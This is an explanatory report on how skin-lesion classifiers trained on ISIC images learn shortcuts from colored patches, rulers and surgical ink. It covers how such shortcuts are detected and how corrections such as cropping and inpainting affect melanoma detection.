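# Correcting ruler, patch and skin-marker artifacts in dermatology image classifiers

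## What are the patches, rulers and ink marks in skin images?

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells. It is rarer than other skin cancers but more dangerous, because it can spread quickly to other organs without early treatment. An early melanoma can look much like a nevus (an ordinary benign mole). Scope's *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children* lists the signs that doctors check: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied color, a diameter above 6 millimeters, and change over time. Many doctors also use dermoscopy, examining the spot through a lit magnifier that brings out patterns below the skin's surface. A camera on the magnifier can record this view as a dermoscopic image.

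A lesion classifier is a neural network that takes a skin image and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis, or just for "malignant" against "benign". Developers train it on thousands of images with known diagnoses, adjusting the network until its outputs match those diagnoses. Training does not require the network to use the lesion, so if a sticker or scale bar tends to appear with one diagnosis, the network can lower its training error by relying on that object instead.

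In this report, an artifact is anything in a skin image that is not part of the skin or the lesion. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is medically irrelevant to the diagnosis. Researchers have found classifiers that use colored patches, rulers and surgical ink as shortcuts. They have tried to correct these classifiers by cleaning the images, penalizing the network's explanations during training, removing the artifact from the network's internal representations, and retraining. A correction is useful only if the network can still detect melanomas afterwards, preferably in images from clinics that supplied no training data.

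### The ISIC collections

Most of this work uses images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). ISIC runs a public archive of skin images for teaching, research and the testing of diagnostic algorithms, and has organized competitions on parts of it. The training set of the 2019 competition, usually just "ISIC 2019", has 25,331 dermoscopic images. Steppan and Hanke (2021), in *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning*, describe its three sources:

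- HAM10000, from the Medical University of Vienna, has 10,015 images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, report that pathologists confirmed more than half of the lesions. For the rest, the label comes from follow-up, expert consensus or a microscope examination of the living skin.
- BCN20000, from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, has 19,424 images from 2010 to 2016, of which only part went into the training set. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *BCN20000*, deliberately included hard cases, such as lesions on nails and lesions too large for the magnifier's opening.
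- MSK, a smaller set with images of varying resolution, comes from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center in New York.

The training images fall into eight diagnoses, very unevenly. (The competition's test set had a ninth category for everything else.)

| Diagnosis | Images in ISIC 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 12,875 | 50.8% |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 17.9% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 13.1% |
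| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 10.4% |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 3.4% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 2.5% |
| Vascular lesion | 253 | 1.0% |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 0.9% |

HAM10000 contains 1,113 melanomas, about 11% of its images, compared with about 22% in the other two sources combined. When the sources are merged, any feature that reveals which hospital an image came from carries some information about the diagnosis, even if doctors photographed melanomas the same way as other lesions. Rulers may be one such feature. *CAMEO* (2026), which presents a method for training skin classifiers, describes a bright rectangular ruler in the upper-right corner as a recurring feature of HAM10000.

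### Where the marks come from

The colored patches come from the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC), which followed the moles of schoolchildren in Framingham, Massachusetts. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Stability and Volatility of Melanocytic Nevi* (2011), Scope, Dusza and colleagues photographed the backs of 443 children aged 11 and took dermoscopic close-ups of up to four moles on each child. They stuck a color-coded adhesive dot below each of these moles. The dots let them find the same mole again three years later and served as reference points for calibrating color and position in the photographs.

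The ISIC archive has a collection named "Moles in children", with 9,251 images. The evidence that these moles are benign is a doctor's assessment, a lack of change in repeated images, or both. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues examined the first 10,000 images they downloaded from the archive and found that all the images with such patches came from the SONIC study and showed benign nevi in children. A patch therefore predicts "benign" because the study's participants were children, in whom melanoma is very rare.

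The moles in these pictures, as well as the patches, set them apart. Scope reports that 34% of the back moles in SONIC had a globular pattern (made of small round clumps) at age 11, and 11% had a reticular one (a net of lines). Among adults in their thirties, 61% of moles on the trunk are reticular. A network could learn to recognize children's moles, or the study's camera, and covering the patches would leave those cues in place.

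The patch is an adhesive dot that appears in images as a round or oval area of flat color, usually cut off by the edge of the frame. It is also called a sticker. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call it a band-aid, and *Patchnet* (2017) uses "bandages", although it covers no wound. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, write "colour calibration charts", after one of its uses. *Using Spatial Logic and Model Checking for Nevus Segmentation* (2020) gives a rule for finding it automatically as a blue, red or green region that touches the border, covers no more than 40% of the image and has a compact shape. The rule can't rely on color alone because moles and skin sometimes have colors in the same range.

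Doctors include rulers in skin images to record the size of a lesion, which matters in diagnosis. In a count they call very rough, Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13% of cancerous images and 5% of benign ones. Their explanation is that a doctor who suspects or has diagnosed cancer has more reason to record the lesion's size. At those rates, about 23% of the images with a ruler in their set of 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images would be malignant, compared with 10.5% of all the images. A ruler is therefore a useful but far from reliable hint of malignancy for a network.

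Ink marks come from clinicians who outline an area of interest on the skin, for instance before surgery. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) separates these marks from plainly irrelevant artifacts like watermarks, because a skin marker can have a medical meaning even though it has no causal effect on the diagnosis. A network that relies on ink is relying on a doctor's judgment about what was worth marking, and that judgment is missing for a lesion that no doctor has examined yet.

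### How common the marks are, and how they relate to diagnosis

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*. They went through ISIC 2019 and made masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels belong to an artifact. They found 9,187 images with vignetting (dark corners or a dark circular frame from the magnifier's lens), 3,445 with ruler marks and 621 with ink. Annotators outlined the ink by hand, and three reviewers checked the result. For rulers and hair, a neural network named ChimeraNet generated draft masks, and people corrected them where needed. The ruler count is probably less reliable than the ink count, because ChimeraNet had reached a Jaccard index of only 0.65 on HAM10000 (the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by their combined area). Rulers and hair also share one mask file per image, which makes it harder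 to study rulers alone. The dataset has no masks for colored patches.

Wegley and colleagues give totals but no breakdown by diagnosis. An older, smaller annotation does relate artifacts to diagnosis. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labeled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 images from the 2018 competition and computed the Spearman correlation of each with the diagnosis. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the artifact is more frequent among malignant lesions and negative when it is more frequent among benign ones.

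| Artifact | Images in ISIC 2019 (Wegley and colleagues) | Share of ISIC 2019 | Correlation with malignancy, 2018 images (Bissoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 9,187 | 36.3% | 0.08 |
| Ruler | 3,445 | 13.6% | 0.10 |
| Ink | 621 | 2.5% | −0.07 |
| Colored patch | not annotated | – | −0.13 |

These associations are weak. Squaring the largest, −0.13, shows that patches account for less than 2% of the variation in diagnosis. The sign of the ink correlation is surprising if one expects ink around suspicious lesions, but the reason may be that many suspicious lesions turn out to be benign. Bissoto and colleagues offered two explanations of how networks could still go wrong on such data. A network might combine many weak cues into a strong one, or, as they thought more likely, the errors might come from subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

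There is a further possibility, which is that a weak average hides a rule without exceptions. Rieger and colleagues built a larger dataset by downloading images directly from the archive, SONIC included, and others reused their code. The counts vary a little between downloads, but the pattern does not. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports patches in 9,209 of 19,370 benign images, a number close to the 9,251 images of the children's collection. Nauta and colleagues found them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. The figures of Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, make this table:

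| | Patch | No patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,349 | 9,532 | 17,881 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,513 | 2,513 |

In these data, every image with a patch shows a benign lesion, so none shows a melanoma. Yet the correlation coefficient between patches and malignancy, calculated from this table, is only about −0.31, because more than half of the benign images have no patch either. The absence of a patch is also informative, since 21% of the images without one are malignant, compared with 12% overall.

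The figure of "about half of the benign images" applies to this archive download, not to ISIC 2019. ISIC 2019 draws on Vienna, Barcelona and MSK and does not list the children's collection as a source.

An ordinary test cannot reveal that a network relies on the patch. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, a fifth in the case of Nauta and colleagues. As in the full data, every patched image in the test set is benign, so relying on the patch gives the right answer each time. The error would only show on a melanoma with a patch, so Le and colleagues had to make such images by adding patches to 479 malignant test images.

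### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and macro F1

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions it does not flag. If a classifier flags 80 of 100 melanomas and 90 of 900 benign lesions, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, because it did not flag 810 of the 900 benign lesions.

Suppose that 450 of the benign images have a patch, and that all 90 false alarms come from the 450 without one. The specificity is then 100% on images with patches and 80% on images without. A clinic that doesn't use patches would have a false-alarm rate of 20%, twice the overall rate of 10%. The 80% sensitivity was measured only on melanomas without patches, so the sensitivity for melanomas with patches is unknown.

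Sensitivity and specificity depend on the probability threshold for flagging an image. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patches inflate it. Suppose half of the benign images have a patch and the network scores all of them below every melanoma. Every comparison with those images is then correct, so an AUC of 0.80 on the remaining images becomes 0.90 overall.

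The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are melanomas, with recall, which for melanoma is the same as sensitivity. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, precision for melanoma is 80 out of 170, or 47%, and F1 is 0.59. F1 for the benign class is 0.94. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, here 0.76, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, which matters when the data are this imbalanced. A classifier that labels every image benign would have 90% accuracy on this test set, but a macro F1 of 0.47 and a sensitivity of zero.

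### Activations and attribution maps

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes a set of numbers from the previous layer's output. An image's activations at a given layer are the list of numbers that layer computes. We can split the network after that layer into a first part that turns the image into this list and a second part that turns the list into a diagnosis. In many image networks, a layer consists of channels, each of which responds to a visual pattern at every position in the image. Pahde and colleagues keep only each channel's largest value, so a patch affects the list in much the same way wherever it lies.

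An artifact may leave a trace in a network's activations without the network using it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted an artificial microscope lens into ISIC 2019 images and ran them through a network trained on images without one. By their measure, which splits the variation in a layer's activations among the possible causes, the early layers encoded the lens but the last layers hardly did. They trained a second network with the lens on 40% of the melanomas, and in that network the lens accounted for a large share of the variation all the way to the output.

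An attribution map is a heatmap that estimates how much each pixel contributed to one prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer by its influence on the score and adds the channels up into a coarser map. Artifact relevance is the share of the map's total that falls on the artifact, such as 30% on a ruler. This share depends partly on the mapping method. *CAMEO* attributes the bright spot that its maps put on the corner ruler partly to its method, a relative of Grad-CAM that responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. A highlighted ruler is therefore a reason to test the network with and without it, but does not prove that the diagnosis depends on the ruler.

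## How do we know that classifiers use these marks?

The most direct test is to show a network the same lesion with and without the mark. The lesion and its diagnosis stay the same, so a large change in the score has to come from the mark. Dermatologists have tested commercial networks this way for both surgical ink and rulers.

### The same lesion with and without a mark

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested how marker ink affects a classifier. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas) on bare skin, and again after applying gentian violet, a dye used in surgical markers. They also cropped the marked images by hand to remove the ink. They then scored all three sets with a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

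| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nevi wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and false positives more than tripled. Sensitivity also rose, but only because the network detected the one melanoma it had missed before, and higher scores overall would do that even if the network were no better at telling melanomas from nevi. It became worse at this, as the AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.922. Adding the same amount to every score would have left the AUC unchanged, so the ink must have moved some nevi above melanomas that had ranked higher.

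The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret because these images produced fewer false alarms than the images that never had ink. Cropping must therefore have done something besides removing the ink, perhaps enlarging the lesion or cutting away other distractions.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the network's training images. That is plausible, but in the 2018 ISIC images ink was slightly more common on benign lesions, so a network trained only on ISIC might react to ink differently.

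Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran a similar test on rulers. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, and tested them on Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. This isolates the effect of the mark better than the ink comparison does, because only the bar changes, whereas two photographs of the same mole always differ a little.

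Without a scale bar in the image, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars tested cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged all 107 nevi as melanoma. The other two bars caused no significant loss of specificity, so a test with a single ruler design could easily have missed the problem. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% with every bar, so the network missed at least one melanoma even when it flagged every nevus. Two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to guessing.

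Both studies found false alarms, which lead to unnecessary biopsies and worry. A colored patch should be more dangerous, because networks associate patches with benign lesions and could therefore miss a melanoma that appears with one. Neither study tested patches, and 23 melanomas are too few to measure a modest loss of sensitivity (in the ink study, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on unmarked lesions was 79% to 99.2%). Nauta and colleagues tested patches by inserting them into images of malignant lesions.

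### Hiding the lesion

A paired test only works for a mark that someone already suspects. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tried a broader test, in which they hid the lesion and measured how well a network could still classify the images. They removed information from 2,594 ISIC images in stages. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible, then covered the outline with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to about 70% of the image or more to hide the lesion's size. At each stage they trained a network on the altered images and tested it on other images altered in the same way. As a check, they also tried completely black images, which gave the expected AUC of 0.5.

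A year later, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment and also erased the background, replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. This removed skin, hair, rulers and patches.

| What the image shows of the lesion | AUC, real background | AUC, background erased |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 |
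| Black rectangle over about 70% of the image or more | 0.711 | 0.598 |

A network given little more than a rim of skin around a black rectangle thus reached an AUC of 0.711. The 2019 paper contrasts this with 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, but they judged a different set of images, so the comparison means little.

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a black rectangle over a lesion still shows how large the lesion is, so networks tested on such images may be using size rather than rulers or patches. To measure how well size alone predicts melanoma, they used the share of the image covered by the lesion as its melanoma score, without a network. On 10,426 test images from ISIC 2019 and 2020, this gave an AUC of 0.72. The area of a rectangle around the lesion also gave 0.72, and enlarging the rectangle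 to at least 70% of the image still gave 0.62. Size is a real diagnostic sign, so a network that uses it is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

The right-hand column of the table partly supports them. With the background erased, the images in the last two rows show only the rectangle's size, shape and position, and the networks still scored 0.670 and 0.598. But the real background added 10 to 11 points to each score, which the size of the lesion can't explain, so something in the visible rim was also informative. It could be artifacts, the color balance of a particular camera, or the patient's skin, which gives some indication of age and is legitimate evidence for a diagnosis.

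The classifiers probably used more than patches. The 2019 team also trained on ISIC and tested on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and the AUC was still 0.715 with the largest rectangle. When Bissoto and colleagues later labeled the artifacts in the Atlas by hand, they found no patches.

A more basic limit of these experiments is that the networks were given images without the lesion, so they could only use what was left. The results show that the background contains information about the diagnosis, but a network that is also given the lesion may not rely on it.

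Bolelli and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had removed one clinical sign at a time, and performance barely changed. Their EfficientNet-B3 network had an AUC of 0.967 on normal images, 0.945 on images made symmetrical, 0.961 with the lesion's border covered and 0.956 in grayscale. They take this to mean that the remaining clinical signs are enough. But the results would look much the same if the network relied on the background, since all three changes leave much of it in place.

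In a more telling experiment, they cropped or padded each image until the lesion filled 80% of it, to remove differences in lesion size. This cut away much of the background in most images, presumably including many rulers and patches. The AUC was 0.972, no worse than before. For a second network, ResNet-152, it went from 0.957 to 0.955. So networks can do very well on ISIC without most of the background.

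They also tested on an external set of 25,849 images from the University Hospital of Modena. The AUC of EfficientNet-B3 fell from 0.967 to 0.798, and its sensitivity at the same threshold fell from 71.8% to 50.4%. They consider this satisfactory for a network not adjusted to the new hospital. Only 7% of the Modena images have rulers, 1.9% have ink and none have patches, so the test could show little about how these marks affect predictions. The drop also doesn't prove that the network relies on artifacts, because the hospitals differ in many other ways.

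The dispute is mostly about how much of the reported accuracy on ISIC comes from shortcuts. Bolelli and colleagues make a good case that the hidden-lesion experiments exaggerated this share, but they don't claim that ISIC has no biases. Their objection does not affect the paired tests, because the lesion is the same size with and without the mark, and they did not run tests of their own that added marks to images. A network can learn about lesions and still be misled by marks. The one in the ink study must have learned a great deal about lesions, since it had an AUC of 0.969 on unmarked ones, but ink still led it to flag more than half of the nevi.

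### Comparing images with the same diagnosis

The commercial networks in the paired tests may have been trained on images quite different from ISIC's. Reimers and colleagues tested two designs that had done well in ISIC events, both trained on ISIC data. One was a set of networks by Perez and colleagues for detecting melanoma or seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth). The other was a reduced version of the 2019 competition's winning ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged.

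They looked for a statistical link between patches and predictions, without editing any images. A simple correlation would not show that the classifier uses the patches, because patches occur only with benign lesions, and even a perfect classifier would give patched images low melanoma scores. So they compared images with the same diagnosis. If the melanoma score of benign lesions still varies with patch area, the diagnosis cannot be the reason. Formally, they tested whether the patch area X and the prediction Ŷ are independent given the true diagnosis Y.

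The simplest of their three tests works as follows:

1. Subtract from each patch area the average for images with that diagnosis, and do the same for the predictions.
2. Compute how much of the remaining variation in the predictions a straight-line relation to patch area explains.
3. Shuffle the values a thousand times and recompute this figure each time.
4. Call the link significant if the real figure is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones.

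This test detects only linear relationships, so the researchers added two tests that can detect nonlinear ones. They counted a feature as used when at least two of the three tests agreed.

By this standard, 22 of 23 classifiers used the patches, all except a detector of seborrheic keratosis. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, since eight of the 23 are separate outputs of one ensemble, and several others differ only in how they combine predictions for altered copies of the same image. Still, all nine melanoma detectors and all eight ensemble outputs used the patches. The melanoma detectors all relied on proper signs too, namely the lesion's asymmetry and border. Twenty of the 23 classifiers used the patient's age.

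Reimers and colleagues checked how often the method gives false positives by testing four features that should not matter, such as the lesion's angle in the image. Only 2 of 92 results were positive. Both came from the ensemble and concerned an image's position in the ISIC archive. Images from the same source are numbered consecutively there, so even these two results might reflect the ensemble actually recognizing the source.

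The method is especially weak for patches, because a network that recognized children's moles or the SONIC study's camera would also score benign images with patches differently from those without. The test shows that predictions vary with patches within a diagnosis. The patches themselves are most likely part of the reason, but confirming this requires adding a patch to an image or removing one.

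### Finding shortcuts without knowing them in advance

All of these tests except the hidden-lesion experiments require someone to suspect a particular artifact, such as ink, before testing for it. Researchers can instead search the network's behavior for oddities, usually with attribution maps. But each map explains one prediction, and nobody can study 25,000 of them carefully.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automates most of this work. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended it to large datasets, including ISIC 2019. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The method has four steps:

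1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class.
2. Group the maps into clusters, so that images the network judged in a similar way end up together.
3. Rank the clusters by how cleanly they separate from the rest.
4. Look at the images in the most distinct clusters and decide whether what they share is medically relevant.

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation. In its simplest form, each unit k divides its relevance R (its share of the output score) among the units j that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

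R(j←k) = R(k) × a(j)w(jk) / Σᵢ a(i)w(ik)

Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of its connection to unit k. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. No relevance is lost in this division, so the maps of different images are comparable.

The clustering works because lesions vary a lot, while a sticker looks much the same in every image. When a network bases its decisions on stickers, the maps for those images resemble each other and differ from the rest. A person still has to judge what a cluster represents, since it could just as well be an unusual type of mole. Anders and colleagues note that distinguishing a shortcut from a legitimate sign often depends on expert knowledge.

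Concept Relevance Propagation starts with one unit of the network rather than one image. It finds the few images in which that unit contributed most to the prediction, traces the contribution back to the pixels, and darkens the irrelevant parts. If all of these images show the edge of a sticker, the unit has probably learned to detect stickers, and it matters to the diagnosis.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, used both methods on networks trained on ISIC 2019. In a VGG-16 network, Concept Relevance Propagation found patches, rulers and skin markers. SpRAy also found the patches, as an isolated cluster. These results also show that ISIC 2019 contains some patched images, although its listed sources do not include the children's collection.

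The two methods can give different results. Pahde and colleagues also studied a network that estimates children's age from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists put a small lead "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. Because the images are scaled so that all hands are about the same size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand. Concept Relevance Propagation showed that the network used the letter, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it, so the absence of a SpRAy cluster does not rule out a shortcut. Neither method helps much with a cue that has no specific location in the image, such as an overall color cast.

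Pahde and colleagues then tested whether the marks they had found changed predictions. They cut patches, rulers and ink out of some images and pasted them into others. The VGG-16 network's F1 score was 73.9% on the original test images. It fell to 59.7% with added patches, 60.5% with rulers and 61.3% with ink. Some of that drop may have occurred because a pasted object can cover part of the lesion. But the result agrees with the paired tests, this time for a network trained on ISIC.

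### Do the explanations find what a classifier really uses?

Explanation methods can be wrong, and their errors are hard to notice because normally nobody knows what a network really uses. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) got around this by training control classifiers to each detect one visible structure in lesions, such as a pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), so they knew what each one used. A good explanation method should rank that structure as the most important.

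Researchers compared two main methods. The first audits the classifier with generated images. They trained an image generator with seven controls, one for each structure on a checklist that dermatologists use. Turning up one control while keeping the other settings fixed produces a series of artificial images in which, ideally, only that structure changes. The audit measures how much the classifier's score changes along the series.

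The second method uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in activation space that separate images with a structure from images without it. It counts how often a small step along such a direction would raise the classifier's score.

The first attempt failed. Rahman and colleagues had trained one of the control classifiers to detect a blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over part of a lesion, by comparing the quarter of images with the highest veil scores to the quarter with the lowest. But hardly any images have a veil (only 41 of 33,126 scored 0.5 or more), so the two groups differed far more in their blood vessels than in their veils. The classifier apparently learned other structures that correlated with the label, and the audit reported blood vessels and pigmentation. Under the rule set in advance, the audit had failed. The concept activation vectors passed because they came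 from the same misleading scores.

Rahman and colleagues then paired images that differed in one structure but were closely matched in the other six. They trained 16 new control classifiers on such pairs, four for each of four structures. The audit identified the right structure in all 16. Concept activation vectors did so in 11, failing on all four transformer classifiers (ViT-B/16) and one of the twelve ResNet-50 classifiers.

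The weakness arises partly because some networks apply only an average and a weighted sum between their last layers and the output. In these networks, a step in a given direction at those layers changes the score by the same amount for every image, so the method can only return "always" or "never". Rahman and colleagues caution that other ways of computing the vectors may do better.

The audit also produced false positives. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, with "melanoma" and "benign" assigned to the images at random. These classifiers could not have learned anything about melanoma, yet 13% of the tests on them found a significant positive effect, and the audit would have counted 4 of the 18 as genuine detectors of pigmentation. Any network's output changes somewhat when an image changes, and even a tiny change becomes statistically significant if it goes in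 the same direction across dozens of generated images.

The size of the effect separated the real detectors from the shuffled ones. Rahman and colleagues calculated each classifier's margin by subtracting the largest effect of any other structure from the effect of the target structure, then dividing by the normal spread of the classifier's scores. For pigment network and blood vessels, all eight control classifiers (four from the first set, four from a second set with labels from another model) had larger margins than any shuffled classifier. For pigmentation, seven of eight did. For regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred), the margins were close to zero, so the audit's success there is much less convincing.

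Even a clear result does not show which image feature caused it. Turning up the generator's pigmentation control raised the measured veil more than the measured pigmentation, so a classifier whose output changes across the resulting images might be responding to either.

Rahman and colleagues did not test patches, rulers or ink. These may be easier to find than a faint veil because they are distinct objects with sharp edges, but the same checks apply. A developer who sees 30% of an attribution map fall on a ruler, or a significant score for a "patch" direction, should run the same method on a network trained on shuffled diagnoses and compare the results. It also helps to train a network to detect rulers and confirm that the method identifies the ruler. For a mark already suspected, a paired test is still better because it needs no explanation method.

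## Does cleaning the images or the training set remove the shortcut?

The simplest corrections change the images without changing the network's design. Developers can drop images with artifacts, crop out or paint over the artifacts, or add them to images of every class so that the artifacts no longer predict the diagnosis. They can apply these corrections to the training images, so that a new network has no shortcut to learn, or to each new image before an existing network classifies it.

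### Dropping images

Dropping every image with a colored patch from the ISIC archive download would remove no melanomas but almost half of the benign images. Rieger and colleagues trained one of their comparison networks on such a reduced set. Dropping all images with rulers would be worse, because at the rates in their rough count it would remove 13% of the cancers and only 5% of the benign lesions.

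Filtering for several things at once removes many images. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* started with 668 images and kept 349, one per patient. The researchers excluded images with hair or ink, lesions that extended past the frame, and ulcerated or raised lesions, because their software could not measure them. Ulcerated and raised melanomas tend to be more dangerous, and a network trained on the remaining images would have few examples of them to learn from.

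Someone also has to find the images to drop, though a vision-language model (a network trained on images paired with text) can do some of the sorting.

### Cropping and cutting out the lesion

Cropping keeps the image but removes its edges, where most patches are. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* reports that, in early experiments, its networks were using the patches in ISIC images. The study then cropped the images by hand, leaving a margin around each lesion no wider than the lesion itself. This removed patches, rulers and ink only "where possible", since a mark close to the lesion falls inside the margin.

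Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, trained one network to outline lesions, blanked out everything outside the outline, and trained classifiers on the resulting images to tell melanomas from nevi. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, over five training runs.

| Training images | Test images | Whole image | Lesion only |
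|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Same source | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| HAM10000 | External | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| ISIC 2017 | Same source | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| ISIC 2017 | External | 77.6% | 78.2% |

Removing the background lowered performance by two to three points on images from the same source. On external images, it helped a lot in one case and hardly at all in the other. The large gain was on PH2, a Portuguese collection in which most images have black corners. The HAM10000 classifiers trained on whole images had a specificity of only 30.9% on this collection. When Maron and colleagues cropped off the corners, specificity rose to 65.8%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.5%.

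The same cropping lowered the ISIC classifiers' sensitivity from 82% to 67.5%, although it raised their specificity by four points. Maron and colleagues suspect that these classifiers had learned to associate black corners with melanoma. If so, some of their correct detections depended on the corners, and they missed those melanomas once the corners were removed. Cropping may also have distorted the images or cut off parts of lesions.

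When Maron and colleagues replaced the automatic outlines in PH2 with ones drawn by a dermatologist, the specificity of the ISIC classifiers fell from 82.4% to 63.2%. They suggest that the classifiers had adapted to peculiarities of the automatic outlines, such as how smooth the edges were or how much skin they included. *AI-based localization and classification of skin disease with erythema* reports a higher AUC on all three datasets when the lesion was not isolated in dermoscopic images. On HAM10000, the best AUC was 0.891 without this step and 0.871 with it.

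### Painting over the patches

Inpainting paints over an artifact and leaves the rest of the image intact. Nauta and colleagues used it to measure how much a network relied on patches and to correct that reliance. They took a VGG-16 network already trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its final layers on ISIC images. They flagged a lesion if its predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4.

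To test how a patch affects the classification of malignant lesions, researchers cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant test images. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. The patch lowered the predicted probability of malignancy in 98.9% of these, by 0.47 on average, and sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

They then removed patches from benign test images:

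1. They took masks of the patches that Rieger and colleagues had made by looking for regions unlike skin in color.
2. They widened each mask slightly, because a leftover rim of color could lead the inpainting network to restore the patch.
3. They had an inpainting network fill the hole. They had trained it on images without patches, with random oval holes near the edges, so that it would learn to fill them with skin.

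Inpainting over the patches in images of benign lesions raised the classifier's malignancy score in 99.7% of cases and lowered specificity from 99.9% to 78.8%. The inpainting itself is unlikely to be the cause. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random holes in images that never had patches, predictions changed little, with a slight tendency towards benign.

For the correction, they painted over all the patches in the training images and trained the classifier again.

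| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malignant | Sensitivity | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Malignant, the 361 used for insertion | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same 361 with a patch inserted | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign without a patch | Specificity | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Benign with a patch | Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign with the patch painted over | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |

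The retrained classifier missed about 17 more of the 492 malignant lesions than the original did. Its specificity also rose, so the extra misses may mostly reflect a shift in scores that a lower threshold would undo. More seriously, a patch in the image still caused the retrained classifier to miss a third of the malignant lesions.

Nauta and colleagues checked whether the inserted patches had covered something important. When they filled the same areas with artificial skin instead, the large drops disappeared, so the patches were responsible. They explain that the retrained classifier had never seen a patch, which made its response unreliable. Training had removed the reward for using patches without teaching the classifier to ignore them.

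Inpainting can also create a new shortcut. Only benign training images had patches, so only benign images contained artificial skin, which a network could learn to recognize. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence of this, but their results leave some doubt. Filling random holes lowered the original classifier's sensitivity by 3.2 points and the retrained classifier's by 7.5, as would be expected if the retrained classifier had learned to associate artificial skin with benign lesions. As a remedy, they propose filling random areas in other training images too.

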